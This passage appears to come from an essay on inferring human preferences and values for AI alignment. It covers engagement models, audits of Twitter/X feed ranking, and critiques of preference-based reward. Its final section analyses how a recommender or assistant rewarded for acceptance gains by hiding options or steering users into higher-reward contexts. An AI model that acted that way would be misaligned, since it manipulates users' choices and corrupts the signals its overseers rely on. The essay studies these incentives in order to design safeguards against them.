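The first term in each formula covers the time before the reflective side loses interest. The second covers the time after that, when the user is still there only because the impulsive side keeps going. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

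| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Chance of staying interested (q) | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 80% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| 0% | 90% | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from its length. If the platform can change only how strongly its content tempts people to keep watching, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves users with no benefit. If it goes past that setting, users quit abruptly, even though every earlier change had seemed to make them happier.

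If more gripping content is also more valuable, making it somewhat more gripping can raise both viewing and benefit, up to the point where the two diverge. So a platform needs some evidence besides viewing time to know whether its more gripping content is also more valuable.

This model also involves limited consideration. When an item hooks the user, they don't consider leaving, even though they know they could, and a record of what was on the screen wouldn't show this. An analyst who could identify those moments could discard them, like occasions when a person forgot about an option. But Kleinberg and colleagues also decide that the reflective side's wishes are what count. That decision is reasonable for potato chips, but behavior alone can't justify it.

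### What audits of social media found

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

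The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left people feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. People wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

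Participants rated every tweet, so the result doesn't depend on which ones they would have noticed while scrolling, though it does require trusting their answers. Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted, which reduced anger and hostility. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may sincerely want that, but it would not satisfy a developer who hoped to reduce political hostility in general. The study also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

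A newer audit suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They asked people how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. They measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. People's values matched the posts of accounts they followed fairly well (0.30), but were slightly opposed to the values that the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

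The match also depended on what people did with a post:

| Behavior | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts in order to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so the algorithm may have learned to show people things they object to. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, and only 149 participants supplied the engagement data in the table. In a repeat study, the algorithm's choices still conflicted with Democrats' values but very slightly matched Republicans' values. Even so, a developer could reasonably treat a repost as better evidence of approval than a reply, and following an account as better evidence than pausing while scrolling.

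### Preferences as a target and as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would be the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they learn and reflect. They may also face two options so different that neither is better, nor are they equally good, such as political freedom with a risk of poverty and material security without freedom. A single reward score would rank such options anyway.

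People's preferences also adapt to what is available. Someone who has only ever seen a few kinds of job may come to want nothing else, so showing them more options wouldn't immediately reveal a different preference. An assistant could instead aim for what the person would want if they were better informed, which would correct for overlooked hotels and hidden fees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as only a partial solution, because a person's values can also change for reasons other than learning facts. It is then unclear whether the assistant should serve the person's earlier or later values.

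They propose that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would help set. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, help them understand a hard choice without making it for them, and leave room for their values to develop. Preferences would still serve as data. For example, when raters judge how well an answer follows instructions, they are already applying a standard rather than reporting what they would enjoy.

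Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort. A reward function that scores hotels correctly is good enough to help someone book a room, but it is risky for a system to use the same scores as a guide to how that person should live.

Economists have a related defense of using choices. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, agree that satisfying preferences isn't the same as being well off, but argue that preferences can still be good evidence of what benefits people. Daniel Hausman, who also made the point that any ranking can fit a person's choices, names three conditions for this, which Hersch sets out:

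- People have true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible.
- They are competent judges of what is good for them.
- They are trying to promote their own well-being when they choose.

The traveler who misses the best hotel on page four fails the first condition. Inferring the consideration set helps an analyst deal with that failure, but not with failures of the other two conditions. The smoker and the person who gives away her sandwich fail the third, although an assistant shouldn't try to stop her from giving it away.

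Hausman judges when the conditions hold by relying on commonplaces, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad for them. If people choose well in cases where the answer is obvious, we have some reason to trust their choices in similar cases where it isn't. Hersch objects that the same reasoning can justify other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction, and doesn't show which to follow when they disagree. In the Twitter study, for example, viewing time and people's own ratings conflicted for political tweets. The objection is weaker when the measures agree, so a developer can use agreement between choices and later ratings as a reason to act on the inferred reward.

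### What a system can gain by hiding options

The errors so far have been unintended, but a system whose reward depends on people's choices can also gain by changing which options they consider. Suppose a traveler values the Garden Hotel at 2, the Station Hotel at 1 and booking nothing at 0, and chooses by the logit formula with β = 1.

| Hotels shown | Books the Station | Books the Garden | Books nothing | Average value to the traveler |
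|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.58 |
| Station only | 73% | – | 27% | 0.73 |

What a system gains by hiding options depends on what its designers reward. A site rewarded only for Station bookings triples those bookings by hiding the Garden. A site that earns the same reward from any booking would show both hotels, but it would gain if the traveler forgot about rival sites or about staying at home. A system rewarded for predicting choices would also hide the Garden here, since it could then be right 73% of the time instead of 67%, or every time if the traveler had to book something.

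Economists have studied the same incentive in firms. *Consideration Sets and Competitive Marketing* (2011), by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, models firms whose marketing determines what consumers consider. In related work, Eliaz and Spiegler study products that firms use to attract attention to their other offerings. A very light laptop can draw a shopper to a brand, and a celebrity guest can draw a viewer to a channel. Such a product can be worth offering even if few people choose it, so a system that judged items only by how often people chose them would miss the product's main effect.

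A platform can have even more control. In *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (2023), some shoppers have no seller in mind until they see an ad, and then consider only the advertised seller, so sellers can reach them only through the platform. The platform has this power only if it knows more than shoppers do about which product suits them, but knowing slightly more is enough.

Fewer options aren't always worse for people. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models recommendations that determine which products people compare. It cites a field experiment by Long and colleagues in which longer lists of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search. A shorter list may therefore help people or manipulate them. Its length doesn't show which, and neither does the purchase rate, because both kinds of list can raise purchases.

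The problem can also arise in an AI system that wasn't built to sell anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward R(s, c) depends on the situation s and the context c, such as the user's current instructions. If it maximizes total reward over time, it has an incentive to steer the user into contexts where the reward is higher, for instance by persuading them to ask for easier things. The context could also include the options the user is considering. An assistant that is rewarded when people accept its suggestions would then gain by leaving them with only the options they will accept. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that an assistant that satisfies people's stated preferences may be respecting their choices, or may have shaped those preferences.

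Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the assistant to rank outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of contexts. It would try to do well in whatever context the user chose, but would have no reliable preference between contexts, and so no reason to push the user from one to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

A simpler safeguard is to reward the assistant for the value of what the person ends up with, instead of for their acceptance. In the hotel example, showing both hotels then earns 1.58 and hiding the Garden earns 0.73. But this works only if the reward model scores the Garden correctly. If it learned its scores while the Garden was on page four and rated it below zero, showing only the Station would score higher than showing both.
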